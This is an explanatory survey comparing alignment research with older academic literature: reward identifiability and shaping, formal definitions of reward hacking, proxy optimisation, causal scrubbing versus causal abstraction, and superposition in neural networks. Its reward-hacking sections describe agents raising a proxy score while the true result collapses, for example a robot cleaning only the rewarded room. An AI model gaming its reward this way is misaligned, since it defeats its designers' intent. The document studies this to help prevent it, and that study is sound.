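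Their main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation, which is the obvious reply, does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and planner, and show that the three odd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. A realistic account of a person's biases is longer because it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine and how strongly for chocolate. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for simplicity cannot even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

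Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the realistic one is complex, and they label that part a conjecture. They were knowingly extending earlier results. They cite Ng and Russell, and they present their result as a third source of ambiguity alongside the two that Amin and Singh described. They also discuss revealed preference, the economists' practice since the 1940s of inferring what people want from their choices by assuming they choose rationally.

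*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) joins the two older lines of work. It catalogues the changes to a reward function that do not affect, for example, the set of optimal policies or the data that a person's behaviour would produce. If two reward functions produce the same data and the same optimal policies, there is no need to determine which is correct. The paper extends the 1999 shaping theorem to all changes that preserve optimal policies, explains in general terms why several tasks reveal more about a reward function than one does, and addresses an open problem that Leike and other alignment researchers posed in 2018.

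### Defining reward hacking

The shaping theorem applies when the designer already has the right reward and wants to add something to it. Often there is only a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

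J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from one policy to the other improves the score on the proxy and makes the true result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two reward functions are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs, so this proxy seems safe even though it omits the kitchen.

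The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5. Their true rewards, however, are 1 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any randomised policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two reward functions weight those visits differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem.

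Ng, Harada and Russell had asked only which changes to a reward keep the best policies best. Skalse and colleagues compare all policies, because training may stop at any of them. Potential-based bonuses leave these comparisons unchanged too, since they shift every policy's total reward by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem and use it in their proof to count the independent ways visits can vary, but their definition and impossibility result are new.

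Skalse and colleagues' account of earlier work is less reliable. They write that, to their knowledge, a 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues was the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking. That may be true of work that uses the term, but the result about the bicycle that went round in circles appeared at a leading conference in 1998, and an analysis of why such things happen appeared at the same conference a year later. Skalse and colleagues cite only the analysis.

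They also prove that some unhackable proxy always exists when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. The original required at least two policies that behave differently, but two are not enough. A proxy that ranks the two correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them carries no information. The corrected version requires policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line. The paper then extends the theory to agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, and finds a similar impossibility result but no similar guarantee for finite sets of policies.

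Skalse and colleagues note that a pair of rewards can be hackable even if no agent ever hacks it. Pan and colleagues found that optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 experimental settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. A proxy can more easily count as unhackable under this definition, which makes a guarantee possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward repaired by its method is not hackable in this sense.

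Skalse and colleagues do not cite an older result that bears directly on their advice. In 2010 Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. They then searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness, and it was often not fitness itself. An agent with a short life and limited ability to learn did better if it was also rewarded for useful steps that fitness ignored. Nearly all such rewards are hackable by the 2022 definition of Skalse and colleagues, yet they led to higher fitness than using fitness as the reward. The two results do not conflict, because the 2022 result concerns every policy an agent could follow, while the 2010 result concerns the policies a limited learner reaches. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy,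 not as specifications to optimise, which is close to the view that Singh and his colleagues started from.

### Parallels in decision analysis and economics

Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern seen in several experiments, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first during training, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Two older theories from outside machine learning cover parts of this pattern.

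The first result comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. If true values are normally distributed around zero, and the errors are independent and normal with the same spread as the true values, an option with an estimate of 4 has an expected true value of 2. Shrinking each estimate towards the average before comparing them corrects the problem.

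A learned reward is also an estimate, and training searches a huge number of policies for one with a high score, so the curse applies. This explains why the proxy overstates how well the agent is doing, but it does not by itself explain why the true reward collapses. In the example, an option with an estimate of 6 has an expected true value of 3, so searching harder still raises the expected true value, but by less than it raises the estimate. The true reward falls only if the errors are worst among the most extreme policies, or if the agent has to give up something valuable to raise its score.

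Holmström and Milgrom (1991) developed an economic theory of that last possibility. They studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Strong pay for test scores, for example, draws teachers away from what the tests leave out. Let x be the share of effort that goes to the measured task, and let the true value be ln x + ln(1 − x), so that both tasks matter and each has diminishing returns. The proxy is only ln x. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the true value from −2.4 to −1.4. Beyond 0.5, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls, to −2.4 at x = 0.9 and −4.6 at x = 0.99, and it falls without limit as x approaches 1. This reproduces the rise and collapse even though the proxy measures its one task without error.

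Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this sort for AI in 2020. They showed that if a proxy leaves out some of the features people care about, optimising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low, under suitable assumptions that include diminishing returns. Dylan Hadfield-Menell already knew the economics from earlier work with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), they compared a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every eventuality, and explicitly drew on multitask theory. They also stressed that courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps in a human contract, while a machine has none of these unless somebody builds them in.

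Skalse and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, an economist's 1975 remark about monetary policy targets, but not Smith and Winkler or the multitask literature. These omissions probably made no difference to their theorem, which has no obvious counterpart in either field. They may have mattered more for the practical conclusion that designers should restrict the available policies or limit the amount of optimisation. Holmström and Milgrom had given similar advice, to keep incentive pay for measurable work weak when much of the other work can't be measured, and had worked out when it applies.

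### Rewards learned from people and from other models

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a bonus to a task reward from replacing the reward, and puts RLHF among the replacements. The shaping theorem does not cover RLHF because it concerns potential-based bonuses added to an original reward, and RLHF's training signal contains no original reward. An RLHF paper that does not cite Ng, Harada and Russell has therefore not necessarily overlooked relevant work.

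The theorem becomes useful again when a trusted reward exists but is given too rarely. Bahrpeyma mentions a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues that spreads the single score for a finished text over its individual tokens, with its own proof that this leaves the objective unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text to help build the potential, and cites the 1999 theorem for the guarantee that mistakes in the potential will not change which policies are optimal. It also relies on a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko, which lets the potential change during training.

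Bahrpeyma adds conditions for such systems. Modern agents store past moves and learn from them again later. If the system updates the potential and then recomputes only one of the two terms for a stored move, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. The theorem also doesn't predict how a large network will learn in practice. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential measurably improved learning in deep networks, even though it should make no real difference.

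In work on preference learning, Chen and colleagues built six small gridworld tasks to study reward models that learn the wrong feature. In some tasks the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Recordings of agents that go straight to the goal and halt there fit two rewards equally well, one for reaching the goal and one for keeping the water still. This is very nearly the problem Amin and Singh called experimental unidentifiability, and the proposed remedy is similar. Amin and Singh choose the environments that will reveal most about the reward, while Chen and colleagues choose the recordings whose ranking will reveal most. On one task, where the agent has to cross a row of lava, Chen and colleagues' method raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, but they used only five training runs per method, so the statistical support is modest.

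Chen and colleagues cite Skalse and the 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization, but not Amin and Singh, Ng and Russell, or the shaping theorem. Their method differs from Amin and Singh's because they ask people to rank fixed recordings instead of watching an expert in new environments. Both methods choose greedily, but Amin and Singh proved that a greedy choice of environments is close to the best possible, while Chen and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee.

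## Activation patching, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction compared

Interpretability researchers have credited earlier work less reliably than alignment researchers who wrote about rewards, who usually cited the older theorems they built on. This is partly because one experiment acquired several names. Activation patching, interchange interventions and resampling ablations all replace an activation in a network with its value from another input. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing use such replacements in different ways to test an explanation of how a network works.

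### Patching one activation

Consider a toy network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One internal unit computes h1 = a + b, another computes h2 = c, and the output is h1 + h2. A researcher who does not know this can investigate h1 in three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record h1, which is 9.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Now h1 and h2 are both 3, and the output is 6.
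3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h1 with the recorded 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

The output changed, so it depends on h1. The patch alone does not show what h1 represents.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in the language model GPT-2. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find which parts of the network were responsible, they kept "nurse" but set one component to the value it would have had if the word were "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect through that component, and measuring it is activation patching. In a related test with pronouns on GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads (components that move information between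 words) had as much effect as patching all of them.

The idea of an indirect effect comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for cases such as drug trials. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, part of the drug's effect on their health is indirect because it comes from the aspirin. Researchers can measure indirect effects more easily in a network than in a patient, because they can run the network on the same input with and without a change.

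Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation, which they named an interchange intervention. They cite Vig and colleagues but asked a more ambitious question, whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The network had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single noun. "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers, but without "not" the implication runs the other way. A simple algorithm solves the task by storing which noun is more general and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

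If the language model BERT used this algorithm, swapping in the relation stored for another example should change its answer exactly when the algorithm's answer would change. Geiger and colleagues made about 7 million swaps at one location, one for every pair of examples. They found four groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. The largest group contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. They concluded that BERT partially implements the algorithm, but acknowledged that their method did not yet have a formal foundation.

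Neel Nanda's guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the guide also classified patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic. That paper may not be why the earlier history was lost, since *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists it with Vig's work as an application of mediation analysis.

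### Two tests of an explanation

An explanation of the toy network might say that it computes S = a + b and T = c and then outputs O = S + T, with S stored in h1 and T in h2. These three variables form a high-level model, H, of the network, L. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables has the same effects as making the matching interventions on the network:

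τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the model, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the model's variables. In the example, setting S to 9 in the model gives 9 + 3 = 12, which matches the patched network. Researchers usually can't check every activation, so they swap activations between many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network's and the model's outputs agree, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the 2020 experiments on BERT as an early version of this analysis. The group later developed a theory for it, based on a 2019 proposal by Beckers and Halpern.

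*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which the nonprofit alignment group Redwood Research published on the forums, uses swaps to change everything that should not affect the output if the explanation is right, rather than to change S and predict the new output. For the input (1, 2, 3), if h1 stores only a + b, its value can come from any input with the same a + b, such as (0, 3, 8). If h2 stores only c, its value can come from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3). The output is then still 3 + 3 = 6. The full algorithm works backwards from the output, making such replacements at every step, and compares the network's average performance before and after.

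Suppose another network computes the same sums but stores a in h1 and b + c in h2. The first two rows of the table give the test results for the same explanation in both networks. The third row gives the results for a different explanation of the first network.

| Network | Explanation | Interchange test: predicted and actual output | Scrubbing: output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = a + b, h2 = c | h1 stores S, h2 stores T | 12 and 12: passes | 6 and 6: passes |
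| h1 = a, h2 = b + c | h1 stores S, h2 stores T | 12 and 9: fails | 6 and 10: fails |
| h1 = a + b, h2 = c | Each unit stores all three numbers, and the output is the average of the two totals | 10.5 and 12: fails | 6 and 6: passes |

The tests agree on the first two rows. In the third, the explanation is false, but causal scrubbing cannot detect this. Under an explanation in which each unit stores the entire input, an activation can be replaced only with one from an identical input, so nothing changes and the explanation passes.

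Scrubbing can also miss an error because it compares averages. If a, b and c each range evenly from 0 to 9, scrubbing the second network gives wrong answers for individual inputs but leaves the average output at 13.5. A researcher who measured only the average output would accept the false explanation. Measuring the squared error would reveal the problem, because it rises from 0 to 16.5. Redwood Research mostly measured a model's loss, its average error on the task, which makes errors less likely to cancel out.

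In other cases scrubbing is the stricter test. If one unit feeds both a second unit and the output, an ordinary swap sends the same new value along both paths. Scrubbing can send a different value along each path, so it can expose mistakes that an ordinary swap would miss. However, the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that each method it compared accepts some explanations that another rejects. Both tests in the table also share the weakness of checking only the final output. If a network always outputs 0, any explanation of what its internal units do will pass, as long as it also gives an output of 0. A full causal abstraction would have to match the internal values too.

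### How much of causal scrubbing was new

The first version of the 2025 theory paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), already treated mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations as special cases of causal abstraction. The published version adds causal scrubbing, but in a limited sense. Geiger and colleagues' model of scrubbing has an input, an output and a switch indicating whether scrubbing has taken place. The researcher's explanation is used only to choose the replacements, and nobody intervenes on its variables. The formal result therefore does not imply that every explanation that passes scrubbing is a causal abstraction of the network, and the third row of the table is a counterexample.

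Redwood Research's post discusses earlier ablation experiments and the 2022 fact-editing paper, but not the Stanford work. A reader pointed out the similarity to that work in the comments. One person replied that scrubbing was a "pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another researcher listed four differences, all of which they considered matters of implementation, and later co-wrote the 2023 comparison. Garriga-Alonso, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, was another co-author of the comparison, and Geiger gave feedback on it. The forum's open comments partly served as review by someone who knows the literature, though only after publication.

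Published papers had tested explanations by swapping activations by 2020. Causal scrubbing rediscovered that part of the method if its developers had not drawn on those papers, but the missing citation alone is not enough to establish that they hadn't. Its recursive procedure, which applies every permitted replacement at once, was new.

Reading the Stanford papers might have saved some work. One of the developers later asked whether they had needed such a complicated algorithm, and guessed that they had, because they wanted a single score for a whole explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy already provided such a score and takes less compute. It was not a complete substitute, though, because the early Stanford experiments changed only one high-level variable at a time, which can fail when a network has redundant parts. If several units store the same answer and the output follows the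 majority, changing one of them has no effect.

Causal scrubbing also produced results that its developers found useful. A common account of how a small language model continues repeated text recovered only 35% of the model's performance, though several corrections raised this to 86%. For a model that checks whether brackets balance, the score fell from 88% to 72% as the explanation became more specific. One developer later admitted to being unsure what such percentages meant, but credited the negative results with persuading the group to stop working on interpretability. Few others adopted the method, perhaps because it was awkward to implement and made people's explanations look bad.

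Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 because mechanistic interpretability researchers generally judged their explanations by ad hoc methods. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) made the same criticism of interpretability as a whole and proposed mediation analysis as a common foundation. Researchers still use the terms inconsistently. Geiger and colleagues report that "activation patching" sometimes includes setting activations to zero or transforming them arbitrarily, and suggest reserving the term "interchange intervention" for replacing activations with values taken from another input.

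### Finite factored sets and causal representation learning

A related dispute concerned causal theory itself. Causal models usually start from a given list of variables. Finite factored sets, a framework from alignment research, instead start from a set of possible outcomes, which can be divided into independent factors in different ways. For example, we can describe the four outcomes of two coin tosses by the result of each toss, or by the result of the first toss and whether the second matches it. Academics in causal representation learning face a similar problem when they try to recover causal variables from raw data such as pixels.

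In a forum discussion, one researcher presented finite factored sets as alignment work that overlooked this academic literature. Another, who had skimmed the survey cited as evidence and found only standard causal theory, asked for the page where the earlier work covered finite factored sets. The first researcher denied having claimed that it did, and said the two frameworks were different but motivated by the same question. The researcher added that people who had not read the work of the hundreds of others studying that question were unlikely to improve on their answers.

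That is a reasonable argument for reading more, but it does not show that anyone had repeated a result. Neither participant tried to formally compare the two frameworks.

### Is explaining a network like writing a program?

Both tests need an explanation to evaluate, and finding one may be harder than testing it. Stephen Casper, an alignment researcher who has criticised his own community for reading too little outside work, argued that finding an explanation closely resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. Program synthesis is an established field, but its methods scale poorly to large problems. Casper concluded that mechanistic interpretability would have the same difficulty once people could no longer guess the program by hand, and he recommended existing academic methods for turning networks into decision trees or short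 programs.

One respondent called the connection possible but "far from obvious", and thought it fair to urge MI researchers to pay more attention to program synthesis but far too strong to say that they had reinvented it. The respondent added that studying small mechanisms might prove useful in unpredictable ways, as toy problems often have in science. Casper answered that toy problems are fundamentally easier than real ones, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools.

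The reply was right that this is not reinvention, because the two tasks differ. A program synthesiser that has to add three numbers could correctly return either (a + b) + c or a + (b + c). An interpretability researcher wants to know which of them the toy network uses, and no amount of input-output data can settle that. Program synthesis could supply candidate explanations, but choosing between them would still require interventions on the network.

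Casper's practical warning is more persuasive. Geiger and colleagues did not have to search for an algorithm to test in BERT in 2020, because the one they used described how they had built the dataset. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that its early methods were clearly limited, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there. Newer techniques can learn where in a network a variable is stored, but someone still has to propose the variable.

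## Superposition and deceptive alignment beside older work on entanglement and backdoors

Anyone who proposes a variable to test also has to find where the network stores it. A single neuron would be the simplest place, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Alignment researchers call these neurons polysemantic and explain them mainly by superposition, in which a network represents features (properties of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture) as overlapping directions. This lets it represent more features than it has dimensions.

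Academics had written for decades about phenomena similar to superposition, under names such as distributed coding and entanglement. Casper argued that, given this literature, much of the alignment community's work on superposition was not very novel. The publication record offers stronger evidence that this work failed to cite the older research than that it repeated its results.

### Shapes, colours and sparse codes

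The simplest way for a network to represent several things is to use one unit for each. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in their chapter *Distributed Representations* and discussed the alternatives. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared four codes for coloured shapes. Olah (2023) goes through Thorpe's examples in an informal note, also titled *Distributed Representations*.

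Four shapes in four colours make 16 possible objects. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each object, such as a red triangle. A code with separate neurons for each shape and each colour needs 8. A dense code gives each object its own pattern of active neurons and needs only 4, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Thorpe's remaining code represents colours as patterns across one group of neurons and shapes as patterns across another, so neurons A and B active together might mean green.

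Researchers usually placed these codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that the codes mix two separate strategies: composition, which describes an object by independent features such as its colour and shape, and superposition, which represents more items than there are neurons. The two compete for space, because a network that has to represent every combination of its features at once has no room for extra features. Olah made no claim to novelty and asked readers for earlier references. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already complained that the terms "local" and "distributed" were easily misinterpreted and that neuroscience needed a better taxonomy.

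Neuroscientists were also interested in sparse codes, in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Rolls and Treves (1990) found in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks* that sparse coding can increase the storage capacity of some simple memory models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural photographs from as few components as possible, and the components it learned resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The dictionary methods that interpretability researchers use now developed from their method, which is called sparse coding.

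### Entangled factors and overlapping word senses

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, suggested that the success of machine learning often depends on how much a representation "entangles" the factors that explain the data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of a face, whose pixels depend on both the person's identity and their expression. Identity can have the larger effect even when a program only needs to recognise the expression. The goal was to learn features that separate the two.

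Bengio and colleagues' review also covered much of what later work on superposition needed. They listed sparsity among the assumptions that help a model find the underlying factors, and credited it to Olshausen and Field. They also explained why sharing units lets a model represent more with the same number of parameters. With about N parameters, a clustering method can distinguish about N regions of its input, while a sparse code with k active units can distinguish up to about 2^k. However, researchers who took up disentanglement mostly looked for a small number of independent factors.

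NLP researchers came closer to the later idea. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, then asked what happens to a word with several meanings, such as "tie". They found that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings that the separate meanings would have had:

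v_tie ≈ α₁ v_clothing + α₂ v_draw + …

They described the meanings as being in "linear superposition". Under a simple model of how people produce text, they proved that each weight equals the share of uses that have that meaning. If "tie" means the piece of clothing in three quarters of its uses, α₁ is 0.75. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words and trained new embeddings. With 1,000 merged pairs, one standard type of embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the prediction, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, this fell to 0.77.

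The equation alone does not reveal the meanings, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues therefore used sparse coding to explain all the words with one shared dictionary:

v_w = Σ_j α_{w,j} A_j + η_w

Here the A_j are about 2,000 "atoms of discourse", each word w has at most k nonzero weights, and η_w is the remaining error. Because the dictionary is much smaller than the vocabulary, words have to share atoms. For example, "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" can share an atom for clothing, which links one sense of "tie" to related words. Arora and colleagues cited both Faruqui's paper and Olshausen and Field. *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space* (2019), an NLP paper on decomposing embeddings, cited both the 2015 and the 2016 work, so the approach was known in that field.

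### Neurons that respond to cats and cars

Researchers who worked on image networks studied the problem by looking at single neurons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article by Olah and others, showed a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. It compared adding neurons to arithmetic on word embeddings, but noted that researchers had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

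*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first of the Circuits articles, returned to the same neuron and called it polysemantic. It proposed that networks spread a feature across many neurons to fit in more features. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and considered it a serious obstacle to tracing how a network computes. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. NLP researchers were finding the same thing, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the observation to both *Zoom In* and a 2020 paper by Mu and Andreas.

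*Zoom In* acknowledges in one sentence that disentanglement researchers study essentially the same problem, but says they tend to focus on known features in generative models, which produce new data such as images. Casper objected that this sentence, the paper's only one on the older literature, had no citation, and that "entanglement" was a much more standard term at the time than "polysemanticity" or "superposition".

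Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) credited earlier work far more in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They named Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in neural networks that they knew of, traced disentanglement to Bengio and colleagues, and discussed sparse coding and the neuroscience of distributed codes. They claimed only to be the first to demonstrate superposition in a neural network unambiguously.

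Their history also makes it unlikely that the Circuits researchers rediscovered Arora's idea. It credits Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, with extending the idea to other kinds of embeddings, so at least one member of that team probably knew the word-sense work in 2020. Casper, too, thought the team had known the entanglement literature. He had found poor citation and a new name for part of an old subject.

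### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze n features into m dimensions and then recover them. If x is the list of feature values and W is a matrix whose columns are the features' directions, the network computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a constant for each feature.

The smallest interesting arrangement has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

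w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −1/2, so when one feature is active, the network computes an interference of −1/2 for each of the others. The table leaves out b and uses only feature values of 0 and 1.

| Active features | Reading before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
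| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The model recovers a single active feature perfectly because ReLU removes the negative readings. Two active features weaken each other, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore relies on features seldom being active together.

The safe alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. If every feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, dropping one costs an average squared error of p. The triangle costs

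½ · 3p²(1 − p) + 3 · p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below about 0.46. At p = 0.01 its error is about 0.00015 against 0.01, some 66 times smaller, while at p = 0.5 it is slightly higher, 0.56 against 0.5. Without ReLU the triangle would never have the lower error, since even a single active feature would leave an error of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that superposition has no benefit in a purely linear network.

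In their experiments, networks did switch strategy in this way. When features were usually active, a network with 5 dimensions kept the 5 most important of 20 and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. When all features were equally important, their directions formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to toy models.

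"Toy Models of Superposition" borrows a limit on superposition from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovering n values of which only k are non-zero takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. In the toy model, the number of features at a given sparsity can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

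If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers need to recover more directions than the network has neurons. Elhage and colleagues recognised this as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tried to solve it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a list of activations a, an SAE typically computes

f = ReLU(Ea + c) and â = Df + d

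and training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. E, c, D and d are learned, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties.

Arora's equation has the same structure. The columns of D correspond to the atoms of discourse and the values in f to their weights. Arora and colleagues allowed each word at most k atoms and searched for the best ones, while SAE training only discourages large or numerous weights, and the trained SAE computes them in a single step. An SAE can therefore process new activations without a fresh search, which helps because a language model produces new activations for every piece of text, whereas the vocabulary that Arora and colleagues studied was fixed.

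The Conjecture researchers first tested their SAE on artificial data built from known features, so they could check the results. It recovered almost exactly the right features. The results on a small language model were inconclusive, perhaps because the SAEs were too small or had not trained for long enough. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment and released code, since the original code was proprietary. It also mentions other replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

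Two fuller studies of SAEs on language models appeared in 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by a team at Anthropic. The Anthropic team studied a small model with a layer of 512 neurons, and acknowledged substantial earlier work on dictionary learning and disentanglement. The developers of SAEs were thus knowingly applying an existing method in a new setting. Later tests against simpler baselines raised doubts about how useful SAEs are.

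### Whether entanglement and superposition are the same

Casper argued more broadly that two groups of researchers had been working on the same problems under different names, and that the new vocabulary might have isolated them from each other. He thought *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier work much more thoroughly than the previous articles had. But he criticised another 2022 paper from Anthropic, which tried to make neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete. Such competition was an old way to reduce entanglement, and even AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012, used a form of it.

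A small example separates the two concepts. Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, and two neurons:

n₁ = f₁ + f₂, n₂ = f₁ − f₂

Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But the features are not in superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features. Half the sum of the neurons' activations gives f₁ exactly, and half the difference gives f₂, so a researcher can separate the features just by choosing better axes. That is impossible for the three features in the triangle, because a plane has only two dimensions.

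Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to two or more features. Entanglement is therefore the broader concept, and a method that solves entanglement by finding better axes may fail on superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that disentanglement researchers usually trained generative models so that each axis would match a major factor, such as lighting or rotation. Casper did not see why this should matter, since an encoder trained that way can also supply features to a classifier. He is right that the kind of network matters little, but it matters more which features the network represents. Every photograph has some lighting and some camera angle, so these factors are always active, and the last row of the table shows what happens when features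 in superposition are active together. Rare features, such as mentions of a particular minor celebrity, can be in superposition with little interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large numbers of these may be one reason disentanglement is so difficult.

The older literature contains a warning for both groups. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without some assumptions about the model and the data. The simplest example is two independent, normally distributed factors with the same spread. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are also independent and normally distributed, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the real one.

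Sparse features usually break this symmetry. If only one of two features is active at a time, the values along each original axis are mostly zero, while those along the rotated axes are not. SAEs rely on this and also assume that features add up linearly. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that assumptions of this sort are needed, but they may be false for a given network. Saphra and Wiegreffe make the same point about SAEs without mentioning the theorem. Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods and found that researchers seemingly could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. That is a good reason to test SAEs on data whose features are known, as the Conjecture researchers did.

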